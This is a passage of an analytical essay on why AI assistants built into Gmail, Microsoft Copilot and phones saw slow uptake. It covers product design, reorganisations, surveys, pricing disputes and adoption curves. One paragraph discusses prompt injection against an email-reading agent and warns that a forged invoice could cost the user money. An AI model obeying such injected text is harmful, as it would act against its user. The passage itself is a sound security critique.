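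He then wrote his own system prompt, which described a busy 43-year-old who likes one-line emails and often skips punctuation, but tries to be kind. With this prompt and the original request, the model wrote: "Garry, my daughter has the flu. I can't come in today." The table counts the words in each version.

| How Koomen writes the email | Words he types each time | Words in the email |
|---|---|---|
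| By hand | 16 | 16 |
| Request with style instructions added | 65 | About one line |
| Request plus his own system prompt | 28, after typing 86 once | 11 |

The style instructions take up 39 words of the longer request, so the 86-word system prompt saves typing from the third email onwards. But Koomen still types 28 words to get an 11-word email. He could shorten the request to "tell garry flu, not in today", but that is almost the email itself. Koomen concedes that a better system prompt fixes the tone but saves him hardly any time.

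The flu email also suits his argument unusually well. Another of his sample requests, for a complaint to the cable company Comcast about a double bill, is 16 words long, while a usable letter would be several times as long. People writing in a second language may welcome stiff, correct prose. Google said in 2024 that 70% of business users who try the tool end up using its suggestions, which suggests that many people found the drafts good enough.

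Koomen's best evidence comes from demonstrations he ran on GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. It wrote stiffly when he gave it his guess at Google's system prompt and wrote like him when he gave it his own. The model and the request were the same both times, so the system prompt must have made the difference. This was one man's demonstration, not a controlled test, but it is hard to blame a weak model for the tone of Gmail's drafts when a cheaper one could do better.

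### Automating the chore

The essay's title refers to early motor vehicles, whose builders replaced the horse with an engine and changed little else. Koomen's example, a steam carriage from 1803, had wooden seats and no suspension, and would have been so unpleasant at speed that a passenger could sensibly have preferred the horse. In his view, Gmail's team made the same mistake by adding AI to a program designed for people who handle their mail by hand. The drafting tool doesn't read or sort mail, which is most of the work in email.

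Koomen built a small demonstration of the alternative. It goes through an inbox one email at a time and follows the user's written instructions, using tools that let it label an email, archive it or draft a reply. It might archive a sales pitch, but give a note from the boss a high priority and draft an answer. Writing a prompt is much more worthwhile here because the same instructions apply to every email. For someone who receives 50 emails a day, 200 words of instructions would cover 1,000 emails in 20 days. Koomen concludes that most AI apps "should be agent builders, not agents", with developers providing the tools and a screen for checking the results, and users writing the instructions.

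The demonstration used a dozen invented emails, so it can't show how well the assistant would handle a real inbox. If the assistant wrongly archived one email in 100, a person who gets 50 a day would miss one every other day. They might start checking the archive and lose much of the time they had saved.

Koomen is least convincing on security. He predicts that people will one day laugh at having worried about prompt injection, because he sees no sense in a developer protecting its part of the prompt from the user's part. That would be fair if only the developer and the user wrote the prompt, but an agent that reads email also takes in text from strangers. His better answer, elsewhere in the essay, is to limit what the agent's tools can do. The tools in his demonstration can't send anything, but he would also like the agent to pay his bills, and a forged invoice could then cost him money.

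### Copilot's missing links

Late in 2025, Satya Nadella made a similar complaint about his own company's product in an email to engineering leaders working on the consumer version of Copilot, which The Information saw. A manager had pointed out that Google's Gemini was getting better at using files in Google Drive. Nadella wrote that Copilot's connections to Gmail and Outlook mostly "don't really work" and were "not smart".

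He was writing about consumer Copilot, which can read mail only after the user connects an account, so his email doesn't show that the paid workplace version was as bad. *Microsoft's pivotal AI product is running into big problems* (Herrera, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, describes an earlier incident that did involve the workplace version. In about early 2025, Nadella sent a frustrated email after he asked Copilot in Edge, Microsoft's browser, for help with the public web page he was looking at and it couldn't give any. Any leading model of the time could summarise a web page, so the software most likely never passed the page to the model. Microsoft fixed that fault, but users continued to have similar ones.

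A better model can't make up for information that the search step fails to find. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the search finds the right email 60% of the time and the model then reads it correctly 95% of the time. The assistant is right 57% of the time. A perfect model would raise that only to 60%, while a search that succeeded 90% of the time would raise it to about 86% with the same model. A company could therefore install a much stronger model and still hear the same complaints.

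Replying to an email usually takes more than one successful search. Reiser (2026), in *Rebuilding Gmail for the AI future*, describes a home-made system that makes four or five judgements before drafting a reply. It has to establish who the sender is, what the sender and the user last discussed and what each is waiting for. If a plumber proposes Thursday at nine, even a fluent draft can be useless if it doesn't take into account the calendar, the quote the customer accepted and perhaps a text from the neighbour who has the key.

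Some limits are built into the products. According to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, Copilot in OneDrive, the company's file storage service, can compare at most five files at once and can't answer questions about a whole folder. Someone with eight quotes for a new bathroom would have to compare them in batches.

Customers' own disorganized data adds to the problem. Herrera cites analysts at Citi Research who found that some companies used only about 10% of the Copilot seats they paid for. The analysts named "disorganized data silos" as one difficulty. Spataro disputed the finding but gave no user numbers.

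### One Copilot, after more than a dozen

Microsoft's organisation made these faults harder to fix. It had separate teams for the consumer and workplace Copilots, and The Verge's *Microsoft copilot leadership changes consumer commercial* (2026) describes two products that looked different and did not share a common set of features. Nobody was really in charge of Copilot as a whole. When one team improved its mail search, the other team's users presumably had to wait for a similar improvement. At one point Microsoft offered more than a dozen Copilots, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Oreskovic's *Microsoft’s Satya Nadella bet big on OpenAI and Copilot* (2026).

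Spataro told the Journal that Microsoft separated the two main versions to keep work and personal information apart. That is a good reason to separate the data, but Microsoft's merged app shows that doing so doesn't require two sets of software.

By the end of 2025 Nadella was holding weekly meetings with engineers and sending them bug reports, according to The Decoder's *Nadella tells managers Copilot's Gmail and Outlook integrations ‘don't really work’*. He and his deputies also worried that the AI in Office wasn't automating much work, which is similar to Koomen's complaint about Gmail.

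On 17 March 2026 Microsoft combined its consumer and workplace Copilot teams. It told employees that Jacob Andreou would run design, product and engineering for both versions (Nadella and Suleyman, *Announcing Copilot leadership update*). Mustafa Suleyman, who had led the consumer side, would concentrate on building models. Charles Lamanna, one of the executives in charge of the underlying platform, wanted "one backend, one brain" for home and work (Kahn, 2026, *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race*). When the apps began to merge, Microsoft also retired several consumer features, including Copilot Podcasts, Group Chat and an animated character called Mico (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft starts merging its Copilot consumer and business apps*). In October it moved more executives under Lamanna and Andreou after the head of Office announced his departure (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky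 To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership*).

A company doesn't reorganise its most important product over a few bad reviews, so the reorganisation is strong evidence that Microsoft saw a design problem, though weaker evidence that design was the whole problem. Kahn also puts much of the blame on the model. In early 2025 Copilot still ran only on OpenAI's models, although many businesses preferred Anthropic's Claude for complex tasks. Microsoft later added Claude and used it to build Copilot Cowork. Because the company changed its models and its organisation within a few months of each other, outsiders can't separate the effects.

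### Buttons that get in the way

Another complaint about Copilot is that it turns up where people don't want it. Helm (2026), in *Windows 11 To Get a 2026 AI Tax Break*, uses the term "AI tax" for what every product group at Microsoft has to do to promote the company's AI strategy. A team under this pressure can add a button far faster than it can redesign a task, which may be why Notepad, a plain-text editor, got a Copilot button.

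In Microsoft's *Our commitment to Windows quality* (2026), the head of Windows promised fewer "unnecessary Copilot entry points", starting with Notepad and three other small apps. In the first change, a test version of Notepad replaced the Copilot button with a pen icon labelled "writing tools", which opened the same AI functions, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft is removing Copilot branding from Photos, Notepad, and more*.

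Microsoft added a Copilot button to Office that floated over the corner of documents. In Excel it covered cells, and people couldn't dismiss it. Microsoft's *The Copilot Dynamic Action Button in Word Excel and PowerPoint* explains that the button changed how people reach Copilot, not what Copilot can do. After complaints in May 2026, Microsoft agreed to let people move the button back to the toolbar.

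Windows Central's *Microsoft admits forcing the floating Copilot button on Office users* reports that Microsoft nevertheless saw engagement with Copilot rise after introducing the button. Some people may have discovered a useful tool they had overlooked, while others may have clicked the button by accident or while trying to get rid of it. Microsoft hasn't published how many of them came back a month later, which would help to distinguish the two groups. Until it does, a rise in Copilot use during the spring of 2026 is poor evidence that the product had become more helpful.

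### Who would write a system prompt?

Many readers agreed with Koomen about the problem but not about the solution. Torres (2025), in *Why I'm Not Building Horseless Carriages*, likes the analogy but doubts that people want such detailed control over AI, or that personal style matters in every exchange. On the programmers' forum Hacker News, a commenter called mgdev argued that most people would rather have a system that learns their preferences by watching them than one they have to configure.

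Koomen had partly anticipated this. He wanted Gemini to write the first version of the prompt from a user's old emails, so the user would only have to correct it. He also took the rapid spread of ChatGPT as a sign that people would learn to write prompts. But typing a question into ChatGPT is much easier than describing one's writing habits. The essay inspired the investor Tunguz to build a drafting tool that looks up earlier emails with the recipient and imitates his tone. His example is weak evidence of what Gmail's 3 billion users would do, because he was willing to build his own email software.

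Google has good reasons to make a formal voice the default, but they don't justify preventing people from changing it. A breezy note to a judge or an important client can do much more harm than an overly formal one to a friend, and Google can't be sure which the user is writing. Google can also test one system prompt thoroughly before release, which it can't do with millions of different ones. But anyone who never opened the setting would still get the formal voice, and if only one Gmail user in 100 edited the prompt, that would be 30 million people.

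### The redesigns of 2026

Google chose to have Help Me Write learn from the user's own emails and files. 9to5Google's *Gmail making Help Me Write, AI summaries, & Suggested Replies free* reports that Google promised better personalisation when it made the tool free for personal accounts in January 2026. The personalisation reached paying customers in May. Google's *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (2026) describes drafts that match the tone of the user's earlier emails and include facts from Gmail and Drive. In an example from Android Authority's *Google opens its smartest Gmail writing feature to basically everyone* (2026), a worker asks for the budget figures from last month's presentation, and the tool finds them and adds them to the draft.

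Revising a draft in Gmail became easier in July. Until then, users had to choose from preset options such as "Formalize" and "Shorten". Google's *New refinement capabilities allow custom editing with Help me write in Gmail* (2026) announced that they could now type an instruction in their own words, for instance to add a deadline.

These changes deal with much of what Koomen disliked about the drafts, but users still can't see the rules. Google's help page explains how to list the emails and files used for a draft, but it mentions no standing instructions that a user can read or edit. If Gmail learned from years of family email to sign off with "Love, Pete", Koomen would have no obvious way to keep that out of emails to his boss except by correcting each draft.

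Google's announcements list both improvements for business plans and paid consumer plans but not for free accounts, so most Gmail users will go on judging the tool by something closer to the version Koomen criticised. Cost is a weak reason to leave out free accounts. Ten old emails might add 2,000 tokens to a request, which at the late-2025 price of Gemini 2.5 Flash would add 0.06 cents to the 0.17 cents the request already cost.

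Google has also moved towards an assistant that reads email. In October it gave business users in the United States AI Inbox and Gmail Live, which searches several threads to answer a spoken question (Mehta, 2026, *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails*). In November it extended thread summaries and Help Me Write to more work and school accounts (Sood, 2026, *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users*).

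Microsoft went further towards automating whole chores. Copilot Tasks, released to consumers in late February 2026, operates a computer to do errands such as booking a flight or finding a local plumber. Herrera (2026), in *The 33-year-old executive Satya Nadella is trusting to save Microsoft’s AI strategy*, reports that the team built it in about two months and that Andreou tested it by having it order a cheeseburger. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft unveils all-in-one Copilot app, taking on Anthropic and OpenAI*, reports that the Copilot app unveiled in September contains full versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint. After three years of adding an assistant to its existing office programs, Microsoft had moved much nearer to Koomen's idea of designing the product around AI from the start.

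There is little evidence yet that better design has increased use. Google's announcements about Help Me Write include no user numbers from before or after the changes. Microsoft's paid seats doubled between January and July 2026, but the apps began to merge only in August, so the single app can't explain the increase. Tasks, Cowork and the new team structure came early enough to have helped, but so did the addition of Claude and the E7 bundle. Kahn reports that consumer Copilot had stalled at about 20 million weekly users, and that a major redesign in 2025, meant to make it more of a personal assistant, failed to restart growth.

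Google or Microsoft could measure the effect directly. Google, for example, could take a million free accounts, give a random half the personalised drafts, leave the other half with the old ones, and count how many people in each group were still using the tool three months later. Neither company has published such a comparison.

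## The view that most people see little need for these assistants

People may not have much for these assistants to do. The explanations so far assume that people would use them if they were better, safer or easier to use. But if most emails take a minute to write and most phone requests are as simple as asking about the weather, even a perfect assistant would save little time, and people would be right to ignore it.

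### Short replies and simple requests

The best figures on email length are old. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (2015) found that in exchanges between two people, half of all replies had fewer than 43 words and the most common length was five. At 40 words a minute, typing five words takes less than eight seconds, which is less time than it takes to open Help Me Write and describe the email.

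The average reply in the study, however, had 153 words, because some replies were very long. The shorter half of the replies therefore contained at most 14% of all the words. Most emails need no help, but most of the writing is in emails long enough for a draft to be useful. (Some of the longest presumably contained pasted text, which nobody had to write.)

Workers also spend little time on each email, so a summary of one saves only a few seconds. Microsoft's *Breaking down infinite workday*, published in June 2025, reports that workers receive an average of 117 emails a day and skim most of them in under a minute. But at 30 seconds each, 117 emails take nearly an hour, so people may well want help with all of them together. Microsoft sells a product for this problem, although the count comes from its own usage records, not from a survey of how overloaded people feel.

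The popular idea that people use Siri on their phones only for timers and calls is roughly right. YouGov's *Americans use digital assistants mainly for weather, music and timers*, covered in the press in 2025, found that 59% of users check the weather, 51% play music, 47% look up quick answers and 40% set timers or alarms. 9to5Mac also reports that 39% make hands-free calls. These are shares of people, not requests, so someone who sets ten timers a day counts once. Among people who don't use a digital assistant, 42% see no need for one, more than twice the share who cite privacy.

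People formed these habits with assistants that could do little else. Users' most common complaint, at 27%, was that the assistant didn't understand them, and the ability to answer more complex questions tied as the most wanted feature. Someone who asked the old Siri a hard question and got a list of web links had good reason to go back to using it for timers. The survey came before Siri AI, so it doesn't measure what people will ask an assistant that understands them.

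### The cost of checking

Help with a longer task isn't free either, because the user has to check it. Suppose an assistant saves two minutes when it is right, and it is right 80% of the time. Checking takes 30 seconds every time, and a wrong answer costs three more minutes to put right. The average saving, in minutes, is

0.8 × 2 − 0.5 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.5.

A tool that usually saves two minutes therefore gains the user half a minute per task on average. The user typically gains a minute and a half on four of every five tasks and loses three and a half minutes on the other, and the loss is probably easier to remember.

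If e is the share of answers that are wrong, the average saving is 1.5 − 5e minutes. Each extra percentage point of errors reduces the average saving by three seconds, and if more than 30% of answers are wrong, the user would be quicker without the assistant.

The user could also skip the check. The last column of the table shows how large the loss from an unnoticed error would have to be for checking to be worthwhile, assuming that a check catches every error.

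| Share of answers that are wrong | Average saving with checking | Checking is worthwhile if an unnoticed error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87 seconds | 53 minutes |
| 5% | 75 seconds | 13 minutes |
| 10% | 60 seconds | 8 minutes |
| 20% | 30 seconds | 5½ minutes |
| 30% | Nothing | 4 minutes 40 seconds |

Reducing errors from 20% to 10% doubles the time saved, but reducing them from 5% to 1% saves only another 12 seconds. At 1%, errors take up an average of three seconds per task, while checking takes 30. A better model then helps very little unless people trust it enough to stop checking. They might stop checking a note to a colleague, but probably not the date of the plumber's visit if they have to take a day off work to let him in.

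The size of the task matters at least as much as the error rate. If a reply takes 30 seconds to write and the assistant's draft takes 30 seconds to check, the assistant saves no time even if it is never wrong. But if it saves 40 minutes on a long report when it is right, wastes ten when it is wrong, and takes five to check either way, it saves time on average as long as it is wrong less than 70% of the time.

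The same sum gives a rough idea of who should pay for Copilot. At half a minute per task, a worker who uses it for ten tasks a day saves about 100 minutes in a month of 20 working days. If the worker's time costs $30 an hour, that saving is worth $50, more than Copilot's $30 list price. A colleague with five such tasks a day saves only $25 worth of time, so an employer could sensibly buy a licence for the first worker and not the second. All these numbers are invented, and trials that time people at work are a better guide to the real savings.

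### What people tell surveys

Few phone owners seem to see AI as a reason to upgrade. The technology site CNET commissioned YouGov to survey 2,407 American smartphone owners between 29 April and 1 May 2026. According to MacRumors' *Few Smartphone Owners Care About Foldables or AI, Survey Suggests* (2026), 12% said AI features would motivate them to upgrade, compared with 55% for price, 52% for battery life and 27% for the camera.

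This finding helps explain why Morgan Stanley's forecast of a rush to buy iPhones for Apple Intelligence was poor. It is weaker evidence about use, because people may use a feature every day without replacing a phone to get it. Many can already get an AI assistant by installing the ChatGPT app on their current phone. The survey also took place more than a month before Apple presented Siri AI.

Even fewer people want to pay. EMARKETER's *Interest in on-device AI continues to decline, consumers aren’t willing to pay* reports that only 3% of smartphone owners in CNET's 2025 survey were willing to pay extra for AI features, half as many as the previous September. Another 29% didn't find such features helpful and didn't want more of them. EMARKETER's *Consumers unwilling to pay for AI features* reports that half of American owners refused to pay extra. The same article cites a higher figure from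 SellCell, a phone resale site, which found in December 2024 that 11.6% of iPhone owners would pay for an AI subscription. SellCell's figure deserves less weight because the company profits when people replace their phones and benefits from the publicity.

*Most Consumers Are Aware of AI, but One-Third Don’t Want It* (2026), by the market research firm Circana, reports that 86% of American adults know that devices come with AI and that 35% of those people don't want it on theirs. Nearly two-thirds of the people who didn't want it, or about one in five American adults, said their devices already did what they needed. But the other 65% of people who knew about AI wanted it on at least one device, most often the phone. Circana's announcement gives no sample size.

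The strongest of these surveys is *Americans and AI 2026*, for which the non-profit Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 about chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. It found that 51% never use one. Of these non-users, 60% said lack of interest was a major reason, 54% said the same of concern about their personal information, and 45% of distrust of the answers. Less than a third said a major reason was not knowing how to use a chatbot. About 31% of all American adults therefore don't use chatbots and give lack of interest as a major reason.

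Respondents could choose several reasons, and the reasons overlap. Someone who expects a chatbot to get things wrong has little reason to be interested in it. So Pew's 60% probably overestimates the share of non-users who would have no use for a chatbot even if it worked well.

Good surveys of office workers are much harder to find. Gartner found that employees struggled to fit Copilot into their routines, but that doesn't show whether they saw little need for it. They may have struggled because it was useless to them or because nobody had explained it.

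### Three kinds of Gmail user

Blake Barnes, who has run product development for Gmail since January 2025, described three kinds of AI adopter to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google's guru of Gmail says there are 3 different types*. Enthusiasts want to try new ways of working and will accept some risk. Cautious learners aren't sure what part they want AI to play in their lives and want to understand it first. Pragmatists won't configure anything or learn a new routine, and want "useful AI solving a specific problem for them".

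Barnes gave no figures for the size of each group. All three groups consist of people who will adopt AI sooner or later, so the scheme leaves out people who just don't want it in their mail. Pew's results suggest that there are many such people, at least among Americans.

The scheme helps explain some of Google's choices. Koomen's editable system prompt would appeal mainly to enthusiasts, whereas a pragmatist can use an automatic thread summary without learning anything. Barnes also says that many users feel burdened by how much mail they get, and that some are embarrassed by thousands of unread messages. These users clearly need help, but a tool that helps everyone write longer emails may make the problem worse.

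Barnes expects Gmail to move from drafting replies for the user's approval to sending some kinds of reply automatically, if the user wants that. This would remove the 30-second check, which is most of the burden on the user once errors are rare. But the user would also lose the chance to catch a mistake, and Barnes acknowledges that people can lose trust in Gmail very quickly.

### "Microslop" and the disappearing buttons

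Some people are hostile to these assistants, not just indifferent. Critics of Microsoft's habit of putting Copilot everywhere coined the name "Microslop", after "slop", slang for low-quality AI-generated material. Neowin's *"Microslop" memes aside, Microsoft says Copilot is booming* compares the backlash with Copilot's growth in the last quarter of 2025, and discusses whether the critics are a vocal minority and whether the growth comes partly from people who can't avoid the buttons. The second explanation is plausible for the number of daily users, but less so for the 15 million paid seats, because someone has to choose to buy a licence.

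During 2026 Microsoft made Copilot easier to avoid. Besides changing Notepad and the floating Office button, it now lets some organisations uninstall the Copilot app from Windows, Vivek reports. In July, it gave Teams meeting organisers with the right licence a simpler way to turn off Copilot and two other AI tools (Endicott, 2026, *Teams now lets organizers easily shut down Copilot, Facilitator, and Recap*). It also withdrew a Copilot feature from the Windows taskbar to "incorporate feedback" (Windows Central, *Microsoft disables Windows 11's new "Ask Copilot" Taskbar feature*).

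Microsoft hasn't concluded from this that people don't want AI. In October it decided to remove eight AI commands from File Explorer, the Windows file browser, but the functions remained available elsewhere (Claessens, 2026, *Microsoft continue de faire le tri dans Windows 11*). A month earlier, it had said at a Berlin trade fair that it wanted to build AI more deeply into Windows (Claessens, 2026, *Microsoft veut moins de boutons Copilot dans Windows 11*). Some of the removals also have more ordinary causes. The Copilot shortcut in the Teams chat list opened a reduced version of the assistant, and *Microsoft will remove the Copilot shortcut from the Teams chat list* (Endicott, 2026) describes its removal as part of tidying up a fragmented product.

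Office Watch's *Clippy at 30* (2026) compares Copilot's uninvited appearances in Office with Clippy, the animated paperclip that offered advice in Office 97. Microsoft turned Clippy off by default in 2001 and removed it in Office 2007. The comparison is fair as a complaint about interruptions, but people dislike being interrupted whether or not they need help. Many people in the 1990s hated Clippy even though they didn't know how to format a letter in Word.

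### Copilot by default, at a higher price

Microsoft's E7 suite and Google's business plans bundle the assistant with other software, which makes it hard to tell how much people want the assistant itself. Microsoft also bundled its assistant into household plans, starting in Australia and a few other markets, which led to a court case.

On 31 October 2024 Microsoft added Copilot to its home subscriptions in Australia. At the next renewal, the yearly price rose from A$109 to A$159 for the Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for the Family plan. The competition regulator, the ACCC, sued a year later. According to its *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers that they could accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. It didn't mention the "Classic" plan, which let them keep their existing features at the old price,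 without Copilot. Subscribers saw that offer only after they had started to cancel.

If all 2.7 million had paid the increase for one year, Microsoft would have received between A$108 million and A$135 million extra, depending on the mix of plans. The maximum penalty for each breach is at least A$50 million.

Microsoft apologised in November 2025 and offered refunds to subscribers who switched to Classic by the end of the year. The law firm Maddocks (2025) notes that this wasn't a settlement and that the ACCC still wanted penalties. Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026) describes the defence that Microsoft has since filed. Microsoft accepts that its emails didn't mention Classic, but argues that subscribers pay for a product that keeps changing, and that Classic was a "retention offer" for people about to leave. Maddocks thinks Microsoft will struggle to persuade the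 court. The court had not given judgment by 20 July 2026.

A week later, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into the same kind of renewal. The CMA says on its case page, *Microsoft* (2026), that it has made no finding and will give an update by the end of 2026. British customers pay £84.99 a year for the Personal plan with Copilot and £59.99 for Classic, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*. New Zealand's regulator received a similar complaint and decided not to investigate, Gelling (2025) reports in *Microsoft 365 price hike was misleading, alleges Australian regulator*.

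The ACCC believes many subscribers would have chosen Classic if they had known about it. An open choice between paying A$109 without Copilot and A$159 with it would have shown fairly directly what Copilot is worth to people at home. The refund offer came closest to giving them that choice. The Nightly's *Microsoft offers refunds to 3 million Australians after AI subscription confusion* describes messages that set out the plans with and without Copilot. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published how many people switched. That number would be more informative than most of the surveys, although it would understate how many people didn't want Copilot, because many ignore such messages.

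Prices also make small-business sales harder to interpret. Vivek reports that in July 2026 Microsoft raised the American price of its Business Standard plan from $12.50 to $14 per user per month and set the price of the same plan with Copilot at $23.50. Copilot therefore adds $9.50, less than a third of the $30 list price for large organisations. A small company that buys it at the lower price may not think it is worth close to $30.

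### AI that people look for

More than a billion people use AI, and most of them chose to. ChatGPT's users, for example, had to visit a website or install an app. In Pew's survey, 49% of American adults used chatbots, including 66% of those under 30, and the share was rising. McKinsey's *Shopping gets an AI assist* found that 68% of American consumers had used at least one AI tool in the past three months. This is higher than Pew's figure, probably because "AI tool" covers more than chatbots. So a general lack of interest in AI can't explain the slow uptake of built-in assistants. If low demand is the problem, it must be low demand for help inside mail, office programs and phones.

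People can rely on ChatGPT and still see little need for an assistant in their email. In McKinsey's survey, the most common use of AI, at 38% of users, was to research and understand general topics. People ask a chatbot questions they couldn't easily answer themselves, such as how a mortgage works, whereas Help Me Write drafts emails, which they already write several times a day.

Weak demand explains the neglect of drafting tools better than the neglect of search. Finding the date of a plumber's visit in years of old mail is tedious by hand, and a standalone assistant can't do it without access to the mailbox. But most people rarely need to find something like this. Suppose someone does so twice a month, and the assistant saves ten minutes each time. That person would be glad to have it, but a count of daily users would miss them on about 28 days out of 30. At $30 an hour, the 20 minutes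 saved each month are worth $10, a third of the monthly list price of a Copilot licence.

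## The view that adoption is moving at a normal pace

Copilot passed 30 million paid seats in July 2026, less than three years after it went on general sale. That may not be slow for office software. On this view, the products are doing fine and the expectations of 2023 were wrong, because changing how people work with a useful technology may take an employer years, even if buying it takes only a day.

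The usual historical example is the electric motor. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they didn't pass half until around 1919. The economic historian Paul David traced much of the delay to the existing factories. Owners first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the building to suit the work, but few would tear down a working factory to make that change.

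In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they expect the pace of its effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change. AI may well speed up the search for new drugs, for instance, but each drug still has to go through years of clinical trials.

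This view is a founding thesis of Kapoor and colleagues' new research organisation. It concerns society at large, so it is not evidence about Copilot. It also doesn't excuse a vendor for low uptake, because the researchers treat a bottleneck as the start of the analysis and then ask whether anyone can ease it.

### What takes employers so long

An employer has to fund the assistant, run a pilot, tidy up file permissions, train staff and then change work routines to fit it. Contracts slow some of these steps. Large customers typically sign three-year agreements with Microsoft. They can add Copilot licences mid-contract, but a renewal is the natural time to move to a different suite, such as E7. If renewals are spread evenly over the three years, only about one customer in 18 came up for renewal during E7's first two months on sale.

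Many employers have started using AI assistants but have not rolled them out widely. According to *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Copilot Chat use published in May, more than a million companies use Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft had just over 20 million paid seats at the time, an average of about 20 per company if all of them were paying.

A company's routines are harder to change than its contracts. If a team takes turns writing the minutes of its meetings, one member with Copilot can get an automatic summary, but the team will keep writing minutes until everyone has access to the summaries and trusts them. Microsoft reports that its own supply-chain staff simplified six processes before handing parts of them to more than 70 AI agents, and cut the time taken by some of the processes by 75%. The simplifying presumably saved some of that time by itself. Microsoft says most customers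 still give everyone the same tool and leave them to work out what to do with it.

Microsoft (2026) surveyed 20,000 workers who use AI in ten countries for its yearly Work Trend Index, and claims that most organisations aren't keeping up with what their people can now do. That may be true, but a vendor would like to believe it because it puts the blame for slow uptake on customers.

On the October 2026 earnings call, Nadella said that enterprise business is "a decadelong thing." As Millward reports it, he was contrasting a broad business with many companies to one that depends on a few customers buying huge amounts of computing capacity, not forecasting how long workers would take to adopt Copilot. If the remark were such a forecast, nothing that happened by 2026 could refute it. Licence renewals by the first large Copilot customers will be an earlier test, but Microsoft doesn't appear to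 publish a renewal rate.

### Office 365 as a yardstick

Microsoft went through a similarly slow change with Office 365, the subscription it launched in June 2011 to move companies' email and Office software to its own servers. The fairest comparison for Copilot would be the number of Office 365 users in that product's third year, but Microsoft mostly reported growth rates then, as it later did with Copilot.

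In November 2015, nearly four and a half years after its launch, Office 365 had 60 million monthly business users. That was 5% of the about 1.2 billion Office users Microsoft claimed, a total that included people at home. Office 365 reached 100 million business users in April 2017 and 200 million in October 2019, so it added roughly 36 million a year between 2015 and 2019. Copilot added 15 million paid seats in the first half of 2026, a rate of 30 million a year.

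So Copilot's growth looks respectable next to that of Office 365, which nobody now calls a failure. However, the Office 365 figures count people who used it, while Copilot's count licences. Office 365 also replaced software that employers were already paying for and would eventually have had to upgrade, whereas Copilot is an optional extra. On the other hand, moving to Office 365 meant transferring every mailbox, which is much more work than switching on a licence, so Copilot ought to have spread faster if people wanted it.

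A slow start is also very weak evidence of how widely a product will eventually be used. New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end. In the simplest version, the ratio of people who have adopted to people who will adopt later grows by a constant factor in each period. If all 450 million commercial seats will eventually have Copilot, that ratio, in millions of seats, went from 15:435 in January 2026 to 30:420 in July, a factor of about 2.07. If only a fifth (90 million) ever will, it went from 15:75 to 30:60, a factor of 2.5. The table continues both curves.

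| Date | Share with Copilot if every seat eventually gets it | Share with Copilot if a fifth eventually do |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| July 2026 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| January 2027 | 13% | 11% |
| July 2027 | 23% | 15% |
| July 2028 | 57% | 19% |

One of these products becomes as ordinary as email and the other stays a specialist tool, yet their figures barely differ before 2027. Actual sales will be much more uneven than either curve because customers buy in large blocks. The 3.3% figure was too early to show that Copilot had flopped, and the doubling since then doesn't prove that everyone will eventually use it.

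### What happened when workers got a licence

If institutions are the obstacle, workers should benefit once their employer has given them the assistant. The best test is an experiment that Microsoft ran with 66 firms during Copilot's early rollout. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe, Immorlica and Stanton, 2025) covers 7,137 office workers in that experiment over six months. Each firm signed up at least two workers for every licence available in the experiment, and the licences were assigned at random. The groups with and without Copilot should therefore have been similar in other respects.

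In the second half of the experiment, the 80% of licence holders who used Copilot spent two hours less on email each week. An earlier version of the paper reported a drop of 3.6 hours, but only for regular users. Averaged over everyone with a licence, the two results are closer, at 1.3 hours in the earlier version and 1.6 hours (80% of two hours) in the later one.

The earlier version has more detail. Workers had been spending 11.7 hours a week on email, and those with Copilot replied to about as many conversations as before, so they seem to have done the same work in less time. But some may have been reading about their mail in Copilot's chat window instead of in Outlook. Documents that several people worked on were finished sooner. Time in meetings hardly changed, even though licence holders used Copilot most in Teams. They spent about five minutes a week more in meetings, which could easily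 be chance.

Dillon and the other economists think coordination explains the difference. People can change how they handle their own inbox without asking anyone, but everyone in a meeting has to agree to shorten it, and few of their colleagues had Copilot. This is what the slow-adoption view predicts. Another possibility is that Copilot makes meetings more useful, so people hold more of them and use up the time saved.

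The economists also tried to test the idea by comparing workers who had many close colleagues using Copilot with workers who had few. If the idea were right, meetings should have changed more in the first group, but they didn't. Even in that group, though, only 37% of close colleagues had a licence on average, so the comparison could have missed a real effect.

*Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes the largest trial, in which the Government Digital Service gave Copilot licences to 20,000 British civil servants from October to December 2024. Participants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year, and 82% said they wouldn't want to go back to working without it.

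The 26-minute saving is an estimate based on participants' own answers, and nobody timed their work. They chose from a list of ranges, and the figure is an average of the midpoints. The 7,115 people who answered also seem to have been keener on Copilot than those who didn't. Only 2% of them had never used it, whereas usage records show that about a fifth of licence holders didn't use it in a given 30-day period. If the people who didn't answer saved half as much time, the average across both groups would be about 18 minutes.

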